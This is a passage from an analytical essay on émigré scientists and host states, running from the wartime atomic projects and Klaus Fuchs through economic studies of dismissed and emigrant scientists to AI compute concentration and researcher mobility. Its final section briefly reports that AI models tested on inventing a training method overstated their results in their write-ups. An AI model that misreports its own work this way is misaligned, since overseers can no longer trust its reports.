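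Some of Tube Alloys' reactor scientists had already moved to Canada, where they would be closer to American supplies. At the Montreal laboratory, the émigré George Placzek led theory and another émigré, Friedrich Paneth, led chemistry. But the only large source of heavy water was under an American contract, and the Americans would share it only if the laboratory accepted limits on its research. By June 1943 work in Montreal had stopped. It recovered after the United States agreed in April 1944 to supply materials.

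### How Britain lost its bargaining position

In October 1941, when Britain was still ahead in theoretical work, Roosevelt offered a joint effort, but Churchill did not take it up. By early 1942 British visitors found the Americans overtaking Britain. In June Churchill proposed that the two countries pool their information and work as equals, but according to Lee, Roosevelt was no longer interested. On 30 July Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". American officials also suspected ICI of wanting to profit from their research after the war. In early 1943 they restricted the exchange to subjects where British help would benefit the American project.

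Churchill took the matter directly to Roosevelt, and they signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. Churchill made large concessions to regain access to a project that British scientists had helped to start. He gave up any British claim to postwar industrial or commercial uses beyond what the American president considered fair and, according to Lee, accepted an American commander for the invasion of Normandy.

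In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue their countries' atomic cooperation after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April and the agreement did not bind his successor. When a British representative mentioned it in June 1945, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it among naval papers, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, had to do with guns.

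The US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, ended meaningful nuclear cooperation with other countries. Lee describes a newer view among historians that the act continued an existing policy, because the United States had sought a monopoly since the bomb began to look feasible. The restrictions of early 1943 support this view.

Britain had to start its bomb project again. In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". A secret cabinet committee approved building one in January 1947. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. He began by listing what his team would need to know to copy the American plutonium bomb. Britain tested its first bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952.

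### The Soviet project and Klaus Fuchs

The Soviet Union had driven away or killed several of the émigrés it took in during the 1930s. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, names only two German physicists who worked in the Soviet Union before the end of the war, Fritz Lange and Fritz Houtermans. Houtermans was back in Germany from 1940, so only Lange, who worked on centrifuges, was available to the wartime project.

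The Soviet project was still very small in early 1945. Its only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, and the country had made its first kilogram of uranium metal the previous autumn. But the secret police already controlled uranium mining and could supply prisoners as labour. According to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the government created special labour camps for the atomic project and sent many Soviet citizens there when they returned from German captivity. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949. Houghton writes that American officials had considered 1953 the earliest probable date.

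Espionage had helped the Soviet scientists considerably. Fuchs, a German communist who had found refuge in Britain, contacted the Soviet embassy in London soon after joining Tube Alloys. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos in Hans Bethe's division on implosion, which squeezes plutonium with explosives until it becomes critical. He passed on sketches and dimensions of the bomb, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, and later information about the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 he signed a confession at the War Office in London, four days before President Truman ordered further work on the hydrogen bomb, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) recounts. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

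Estimates of how much time Fuchs saved the Soviet project agree fairly closely. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts put it at one to two years, while History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought the spies together had saved one or two years at most, because his colleagues still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves (Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017)). Soviet scientists had reason to play down the help, and former intelligence officers had reason to exaggerate it. In the 1990s, after some of the officers claimed the credit, the scientists published the secret record. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches but said they had still had many questions to solve.

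Fuchs makes it harder to treat émigrés as an asset of their host state. Britain had given him refuge, an education and a post, and the Soviet Union gained knowledge from him without taking him in. But he could pass on only information, which would have been of little use to a country that could not produce plutonium.

### German specialists taken by the victors

In May 1945 the Soviet government sent about 40 of its atomic scientists to Germany to find equipment, uranium and people. Most of the specialists it took east had worked in Germany throughout the war, so they were not émigré scientists. Some volunteered and the Soviet authorities coerced others. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) puts one group recruited for the atomic programme at about 400 scientists and technicians.

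Among the Germans who worked in the Soviet Union, the industrial chemist Nikolaus Riehl contributed most to the first Soviet bomb. He and about a dozen colleagues brought their wartime experience of refining uranium to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where they also had most of Germany's uranium stockpile. By mid-1946 the plant was producing a ton of pure metal a month. At that rate, it would have matched Germany's entire wartime output in just over a year. The CIA estimated that the Germans had probably brought uranium metal production forward by 6 to 12 months. This saving cannot simply be added to the time Fuchs saved, because bomb design and uranium production went on at the same time.

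Other Germans worked on isotope separation at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Gustav Hertz, who had shared a Nobel Prize with James Franck, led one group there. The Germans at Sukhumi developed barriers for gaseous diffusion and an instrument to measure enrichment, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so this work mattered mainly for later weapons. The CIA found no sign that the Germans had contributed directly to weapon design or to the reactors that made plutonium. Soviet teams often worked on the same problems in parallel and received the Germans' results, but seldom shared their own. Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union did not need the Germans to build a bomb, though they did speed up the work.

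The United States took German specialists as well, partly to use their skills and partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 specialists entered the country under Project Paperclip and related programmes, according to *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023). They worked on electronics, solar cells and time standards as well as rockets, and past membership of the Nazi Party did not disqualify them. In 1949 American officials listed Austrians whose return to Austria they wanted to prevent "at all costs", including the émigrés Lise Meitner and Erwin Schrödinger.

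### Comparing the four projects

The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain, which suggests that resources mattered more than émigrés. Even if Fuchs saved the Soviet project two years, it would still have tested first without him. But the Soviet government had also started earlier. Its first test came four years after Hiroshima, and would perhaps have taken six without Fuchs, while Britain's came five years and nine months after its decision to build a bomb in January 1947. Britain's experienced scientists may therefore have made up for some of its lack of money, though they too were building on knowledge from Los Alamos.

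| Country | People | Resources | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American scientists, émigrés, Italian exiles and a British mission | $1,890 million to the end of 1945; 125,310 workers at the peak | 16 July 1945 |
| Soviet Union | Soviet scientists; about 400 German specialists after 1945; information from Fuchs and other spies | High state priority, captured uranium and prison labour; no comparable total cost | 29 August 1949 |
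| Britain | Émigrés and British scientists, many of whom worked in the United States from 1943 | About £0.5 million a year in 1943; a national weapons programme from 1947 | 3 October 1952 |
| Germany | A few dozen scientists early in the war, including Heisenberg and Hahn | About 10 million marks ($4 million) during the war | None |

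## Measuring the lasting gain and loss

Four bomb projects are too few to separate the effect of scientists from that of money. Economists have instead studied university departments, patent classes and individual careers, which are numerous enough to compare statistically. These studies measure papers and patents, so they provide only indirect evidence about weapons.

### Dismissals and bombs

Fabian Waldinger studied whether a university department depends more on human capital (its scientists and their skills) or physical capital (its buildings and equipment). Comparing strong departments with weak ones cannot settle this, because strong departments usually have both: good laboratories attract good scientists, who then attract money for better laboratories. But Germany suffered two shocks that affected scientists and buildings separately. From 1933 the government removed scientists because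 of their ancestry or politics, and about ten years later Allied bombs destroyed university buildings. Departments differed widely in how much they lost each time.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger found that when a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss lasted until 1980. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect faded. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the first fall would take a department from the middle to about the 42nd percentile, and the second would take it to about the 48th.

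These changes are small, but some departments lost far more than a tenth of their scientists. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians. At the same rate, that would mean a fall of about 1.2 standard deviations, enough to take a department from the middle to the bottom eighth, though the effect may not be proportional for losses this large.

In a 2013 working paper version of the study, Waldinger used these effects to estimate how much research Germany lost to each shock up to 1980. He concluded that the dismissals had done about nine times as much damage as the bombing. In the short run, losing a given percentage of scientists did only four times as much damage as losing the same percentage of buildings. The totals also depend on how long each effect lasted and how many scientists and buildings Germany lost, so the ninefold figure is specific to Germany and is not a general measure of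 the value of scientists relative to laboratories.

It is also uncertain because Waldinger compared departments with one another. Suppose a good physicist who would have gone to Göttingen in 1950 went to Munich instead. The gap between the two departments would widen, but Germany as a whole would lose nothing. On the other hand, the comparison misses any harm that all departments shared, such as Germany's isolation from foreign colleagues.

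*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) provides recent evidence. Papers from the country's top 100 universities fell by about 10 per cent, from 8,709 in 2021 to 7,857 in 2022. The war had damaged buildings at 22 of the universities, but Ganguli and Waldinger attribute most of the decline to the loss of scientists and of international collaboration. The evidence is weak because papers take a long time to appear and the study covers less than a year of full-scale war. Only 5.4 per cent of the 535 leading scientists they followed had published from a foreign institution, partly because most men of military age could not leave.

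### Students and colleagues

Waldinger's earlier studies help explain why the loss of scientists lasted so long. In *Quality Matters* (2010), he followed all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Students from the best departments had the best careers, but the most talented students also chose those departments. The dismissals changed the quality of the teaching staff for reasons unrelated to the students' talent, so he could compare students in departments that lost professors with those in departments that did not.

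He rated each professor by the papers they published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932 and by how often others later cited those papers, then averaged the ratings within each department. A department's average could rise after dismissals. Aachen's did when it lost three of its seven mathematicians, because those three had been cited less than their colleagues. The loss at Göttingen was catastrophic. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert at a banquet in 1934 how mathematics there was faring without Jewish influence, Hilbert reportedly replied that there was really none any more.

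The table compares the average outcome for all students with the estimated effect of raising their professors' quality by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
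| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and Waldinger got the same results when he excluded Jewish students, whose own careers the Nazis were disrupting. Some of the harm may still have come from losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis rather than from having weaker professors throughout. Either way, Germany lost some of its next generation of mathematicians along with the people who would have trained them.

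The dismissals did much less harm to the professors who stayed. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing department colleagues, even outstanding ones, made them less productive. One possible reason is that scientists could follow their field through journals and letters, while the person in the next office might work on something else. However, Borjas and Doran, two economists who studied the emigration of Soviet mathematicians, cite research showing that scientists publish much less after an eminent co-author dies.

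If the remaining professors worked as well as before, the departments must have declined for another reason. Waldinger attributes it to the people they hired afterwards. Losing a star was especially damaging because stars attract other successful scientists. Without them, a department made weaker appointments, which presumably made it less attractive to the next candidate. A government can fund a new laboratory more quickly than it can restore a department's reputation.

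### What American chemistry gained

Moser and colleagues measured the American gain in chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. They started with 166 US patent classes in which at least one academic chemist from Germany or Austria had patented an invention between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of these classes. The other 106, where only other German and Austrian chemists had patents, served as a comparison. The comparison classes had to include German or Austrian chemists because German chemists were active in promising fields, which might have grown in America anyway.

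They then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own.

| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before the dismissals | After the dismissals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Comparison classes | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The difference between the two changes is about 108 patents per class per year. Some of it had other causes, so Moser and colleagues adjusted for the age of each field, patenting by inventors from countries that had taken in no dismissed chemists, and companies' agreements to pool patents. That left 75.4 additional patents, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison classes. The increase was larger in classes with several émigré patents than in those with only one.

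The émigrés might have chosen American fields that were about to grow. To address this, Moser and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as Becker and colleagues did with escape networks. They predicted the émigrés' fields from the classes in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when those chemists could hardly have been choosing subjects with later American growth in mind. This raised the estimate to 71 per cent. Moser and colleagues think the simpler method gives too low a figure because of American prejudice and because Britain had first pick of the émigrés. But the higher figure covers only fields that the émigrés had brought from Germany, and measurement error may explain some of the difference.

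Even the lower estimate may be too high. American patenting in the two groups of classes moved roughly in parallel before 1933, which supports comparing them. But when Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue on its own earlier trend, the estimates for many individual years lost statistical significance.

The small number of émigrés is another reason for caution. Moser and colleagues identified only 26 academic chemists who came to the United States, and only 13 of them held American patents. An extra 75.4 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year. Some of these are the same patent counted in more than one class, but the émigrés never received more than about ten a year for any length of time. So few people are unlikely to have caused so large an increase. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were part of a wider movement, and found 34 less senior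 chemists who also moved to the United States and worked in the same fields. The result is therefore better read as an estimate of what happened in fields that attracted German refugees than as the output of 26 people.

### Why newcomers account for the increase

American inventors who were already patenting before 1933 did not benefit. Moser and colleagues followed 210,410 of them and found that those with more of their patents in émigré fields became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent afterwards. The increase in patenting came from people entering those fields. About 58 more American inventors a year entered each émigré class than expected from the comparison classes. Three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 chemical classes, so the émigré fields had not simply taken inventors away from the others.

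Some of the newcomers worked directly with émigrés such as Ernst Berl, a former Darmstadt professor who moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Arnold Weissberger, who joined Kodak after failing to find a university post in Britain. Forty-seven people shared at least one patent with an émigré. Together they had eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in émigré fields. These counts don't prove that the émigrés made their co-inventors more inventive, since many may have been too young to patent earlier. But the counts fit the timing of the overall increase, which peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s, after professors had had time to train and work with younger Americans.

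Because of this delay, most of the measured gain came too late for the Second World War. The method also cannot measure the émigrés' best-known wartime work. Moser and colleagues note that physicists, including those on the Manhattan Project, produced knowledge that was often secret and rarely patented. Hans Bethe's calculations at Los Alamos, for example, would barely appear in patent data, however important they were. The result for chemists also does not necessarily hold for physics, because chemical companies could turn a new compound into a product without building facilities like those at Oak Ridge.

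The émigré chemists were also unusually accomplished. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Moser and her co-authors compare them to today's academic superstars. A country that admitted a larger and more ordinary group of chemists might gain much less from each one.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

A later emigration had a much less favourable result. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) identified 1,051 mathematicians who emigrated after the Soviet Union broke up. Of these, 336 went to the United States, where about 29,400 mathematicians had been active before the collapse.

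Decades of isolation had led Soviet and American mathematicians to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Nobody had chosen a speciality expecting the Soviet Union to fall, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose subjects did not.

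Between 1992 and 2008 the average Soviet émigré mathematician published 20 more papers than the average American. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* that a Soviet visitor had shown him how to approach a problem he had been stuck on for 20 years. But Americans who worked on the same subjects as the émigrés became less productive. They wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the output of American mathematics as a whole. The émigrés' students did well, but the students of Americans who worked on similar subjects lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

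Borjas and Doran explain this by the limited number of university posts and journal pages. When the number of posts is fixed, a brilliant arrival takes one that somebody else would have had. Citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 per cent of new faculty posts in the 1991–92 hiring round, while unemployment among new mathematics doctorates reached 12 per cent.

The two studies disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because neither found that immigrants made established Americans in their fields more productive. American chemistry grew because new people could enter it. A chemical company could hire another inventor whenever it expected to profit, while a mathematics department usually had to wait for a vacancy. Total publications are also a poor measure of growth when journals have limited space, because a better paper may displace a worse one.

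American universities had few posts to offer in the 1930s, so their situation was in some ways closer to that of the mathematicians. The war removed much of this constraint, because the government created thousands of scientific jobs and wanted secret results, which needed no journal space. An émigré at Los Alamos was unlikely to keep an American physicist out of work, so crowding-out has little relevance to the bomb, though it may matter a great deal in peacetime.

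### Why the bomb seems to point the other way

The university departments Waldinger studied suffered much more from losing people than from losing buildings. Yet the Manhattan Project spent more than four fifths of its money on two production sites, and Britain, which had first-rate scientists, could not afford a full-sized separation plant during the war. This may be because universities and weapons projects produce different things. A theorist can write a paper with little more than an office and a library, but the scientists' knowledge at Oak Ridge had no military value until the machinery had produced many kilograms of uranium-235.

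Waldinger also measured the effect of losing part of what a department already had. Scientists who lose a tenth of their rooms can share the rest, and a separation plant with a tenth less capacity would need only about 11 per cent longer to produce the same amount. But Britain in 1943 had no such plant. Results from partly damaged universities do not show what scientists can do when essential equipment does not exist, just as the effect of losing a tenth of the staff does not show what a laboratory could do with no scientists.

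Another explanation is that some equipment is much harder to replace than a university building. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. They excluded accidents that hurt or killed people, to isolate the effect of losing equipment and materials. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. After an accident, a laboratory head published 16 per cent less on average, and output had not recovered 20 years later.

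Recovery depended heavily on what the laboratory had lost. Scientists who lost generic equipment, which they could buy again, recovered within about two years, but those who lost specialised equipment or material they had developed themselves did not. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 caused damage that the university put at $4 million, but one scientist thought the worst loss was a collection of genetic strains that "had taken 14 years to develop". Heads of older laboratories were more likely to recover, often by changing subject, perhaps because their specialised material was already going out of date.

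Baruffaldi and Gaessler consider their findings compatible with Waldinger's. Most of what the bombs destroyed may have been generic or old, and a department can recover by renovating or hiring even if an individual scientist never does. Their study cannot compare the importance of people and equipment, because nobody in it lost colleagues. Older laboratories also tend to have more senior heads with better connections, which might help them recover what they lost.

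The distinction fits some of the wartime evidence. Walther Bothe, for example, needed most of the war to get a cyclotron running. The barriers at Oak Ridge and the reactors at Hanford were also specialised, since nobody sold them. But the United States built those plants in about two years with enormous amounts of money and labour, whereas no amount of labour would have recreated the Santa Cruz strains in that time. Specialised equipment therefore explains why physical capital can matter more than the buildings in Waldinger's study did, but it doesn't explain why only a few countries could build a bomb, which depended as much on the size of the plant as on its novelty.

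The most convincing explanation is that the economists studied places that already had most of what scientists need. The bombed departments recovered in countries that could pay for reconstruction and still had universities to run the new laboratories. If nobody had rebuilt them, the effect of the bombing might have lasted as long as that of the dismissals. All 166 patent classes that Moser and colleagues compared were in the United States. Both groups of classes had access to American companies, universities and a large supply of young chemists, so the contribution of these resources cancels out in the comparison. The 31 per cent is therefore an estimate of what émigrés added to a rich host. The gain's reliance on newcomers to their fields suggests that émigrés would have added much less in a country with few people ready to enter those fields.

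On this reading, the economists' results and the history of the bomb are compatible. Losing scientists does more harm when laboratories are easy to rebuild and good scientists are scarce. Additional scientists achieve little when scientists know what to build but the state lacks factories. Neither Waldinger's estimates nor those of Moser and colleagues can show how large the host's share was, because the studies did not compare host states. Measuring that share would require comparing similar émigrés in rich and poor countries, and there are too few chemists for that, since only five of those dismissed worked in Turkey, compared with 26 in the United States.

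## AI researchers, computing power and host states since 2022

A comparison with the 1930s depends on what AI researchers cost relative to the machines they use, who has those machines, and whether researchers can and do leave. How long their knowledge will stay valuable also matters, because AI systems now do part of the research themselves.

### What AI companies spend on people and compute

AI companies use computing power to develop models, through experiments and training runs, and to run the finished models for customers, which is called inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending and hardware, has broken down the 2025 costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic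 come from press reports near the end of 2025 and are less certain.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

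All three companies spent more than half their money on compute. This is a little like the Manhattan Project, which spent far more on its production plants than on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A small share of the budget doesn't show that the researchers were unimportant in either case.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* by Epoch AI's Josh You. The investment research site Sacra reports that the company spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has roughly tripled its compute spending each year and has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

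Anthropic's compute spending per employee can be roughly estimated from its revenue. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company had revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the year to September. In the third quarter, its revenue was 1.72 times its compute bill. If that ratio held all year, Anthropic spent about $3.8 million per employee on compute. If research took the same share as in 2025, about $2.3 million of that went on research. The headcount may be out of date, so the true figures could be much lower.

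The refugee theorists of the 1930s could do useful work with little more than a subsistence grant. Some AI research, such as mathematical theory and experiments on small models, is still cheap. But a researcher who leaves a leading company and wants to continue the same work needs a host that can provide computing power worth perhaps millions of dollars a year.

The host would also have to pay for a long time. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and about half of it before the end of 2030. Fried puts computing commitments alone at $637 billion and notes that the contracts require minimum payments no matter how much capacity the company uses.

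### One year of AI building and the Manhattan Project

The largest cloud computing companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That is about 23 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $30 billion in recent dollars.

A single data centre can cost as much as the atomic bomb project. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

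The comparison exaggerates in some ways. The $700 billion is a forecast from April that includes leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Adjusting for inflation also ignores the growth of the American economy, so the Manhattan Project was a heavier burden on the country than $30 billion would be today. But companies other than the hyperscalers are also building, and Epoch AI describes total AI capital spending as approaching $1 trillion a year.

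The money also comes from a different source. Roosevelt could fund the bomb without finding a customer for it, whereas the hyperscalers are private companies that expect a return. Epoch AI calculated in June that their capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. A government that wanted to host AI researchers could decide to cover such a shortfall, but few have budgets of this size.

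### Where the compute is

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 went there and about 10 per cent to China, counting chips that China made itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so went to all other countries, including Britain and the European Union.

The American share appears to be rising. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts it at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. It also says that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but a smaller share of compute because it relies more on weaker chips. The report mistakenly places Epoch AI within the University of Washington, so these details need some caution, though its main figures match Epoch AI's own.

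Ownership is just as concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This figure is close to the American share by coincidence, because the American share measures where the chips went rather than who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company based in one country may build its data centres in another.

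The companies that develop the most advanced AI models often own very little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from cloud providers. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, converting different chips into equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
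|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

China ranks second in AI but has far less computing power than its size would suggest. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a national total of around two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

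China cannot easily make up the difference with its own chips either. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the share could fall to about 1 per cent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China's industry and money would make it an exceptionally strong host by most standards, so its difficulties suggest that smaller states could not build their own chip supply quickly.

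However, a state can use compute without owning it. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute in data centres abroad, subject to some restrictions. There is also plenty of compute that the leading developers are not using. In principle, a small host state could rent enough for a group of exiled researchers.

But whoever owns the machines can withdraw access to them. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Governments can also restrict access by changing their export rules. Britain's Montreal laboratory similarly depended on heavy water that the United States could withhold.

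Host states would also have to keep buying chips to maintain their share of computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a buyer who got 10% of the computing power sold in one quarter would get only 4% by buying the same amount a year later. A uranium separation plant did not lose its value in this way, because the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb stayed the same.

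### Researchers who left and researchers who might

The largest recent departure of technical workers from a hostile or repressive state followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad, roughly a tenth of the workforce of Russian IT companies. Some had left because they opposed the war or feared conscription, while others had followed employers that were leaving Russia. Most were programmers and other technical staff, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI researchers Russia lost.

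Shadaev also said that about four fifths of those who had left still worked for Russian companies. He had an interest in playing down the loss, but remote work makes the claim plausible. A programmer in Armenia or Georgia can keep working for an employer in Moscow, whereas a mathematician dismissed from Göttingen in 1933 could not keep teaching there from Cambridge. Emigration therefore no longer always moves a person's skills to the host state.

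Russia tried to keep these workers, for example by exempting many of them from the call-up of September 2022. Reports about China describe more direct pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that the AI company DeepSeek had restricted travel by some staff and was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban on emigration.

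The Nazi government was willing to lose its Jewish scientists, but a government that considers AI central to its power has a strong reason to keep its researchers. It might still drive some away through persecution or incompetence, though the reported travel limits show that officials know what they could lose.

American scientists have also been thinking about leaving, though for different reasons. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports a survey of 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine, taken shortly after the government began major changes to science funding in early 2025. The share who said they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than six months earlier. The share likely to stay in academia fell by 22 points, to barely half.

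These are intentions, and many people who say they may leave never do. Azoulay and colleagues describe only one survey, so the earlier figures probably rest on respondents' memories of how they felt, which anger at the cuts could have biased. Biomedical research also depends heavily on government grants, whereas companies own most of the compute for frontier AI. The survey is therefore a warning about American science in general but weak evidence about AI. Most of those who do go abroad would also be making a career move and could come back, an option few of the refugees of 1933 had.

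In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million programme to attract researchers from abroad in 2025–27, and President Emmanuel Macron promised another €100 million from France. Like the grants of the 1930s, this money can pay salaries and equip ordinary laboratories, but it would do little for anyone who needs a frontier data centre. Anthropic spent an average of more than €500 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

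But researchers who move can matter a great deal to a small country. In *Internationally mobile researchers contribute to scientific production far beyond their share*, Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Zagheni (2026) studied more than 30 million publications by more than 19 million researchers between 1996 and 2021. They counted researchers as mobile if their first and last publications came from different countries. Mobile researchers produced about 20 per cent of publications in advanced economies, but about 80 per cent in some small countries, where they made up close to 60 per cent of researchers.

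The study does not show that moving made these people more productive, because able researchers may find it easier to move. It also groups refugees with people who moved for a better job, and it cannot track people who join a company and stop publishing, as AI researchers often do. Still, the pattern resembles Istanbul in the 1930s, where a few dozen émigrés could transform a university. In both cases the gain was in research and teaching, which a small country can fund.

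### How far AI can replace the researchers

An exiled AI researcher is worth less to a host state if an AI system can do the same work, and companies are trying to build such systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, has recently been doubling about every month.

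So far, AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new way of training AI. People had recently devised a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but the models tested had never seen it. Epoch AI measured how much of that method's improvement they could match. The best attempt reached 15 per cent, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups also overstated the results.

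A second test supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that most other tests miss this weakness because they set narrow tasks with answers that a computer can check.

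Otto Frisch showed this kind of judgement when he asked about pure uranium-235. If today's models are weak at finding such questions, a researcher with a good sense of which ideas will work who emigrates still brings the host state something it can't get by renting more chips. But one test used only a single training method and the other used only two papers, so a slightly better model or a different choice of problem could change the result.

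The evidence on the other side is the speed at which models are improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models' time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

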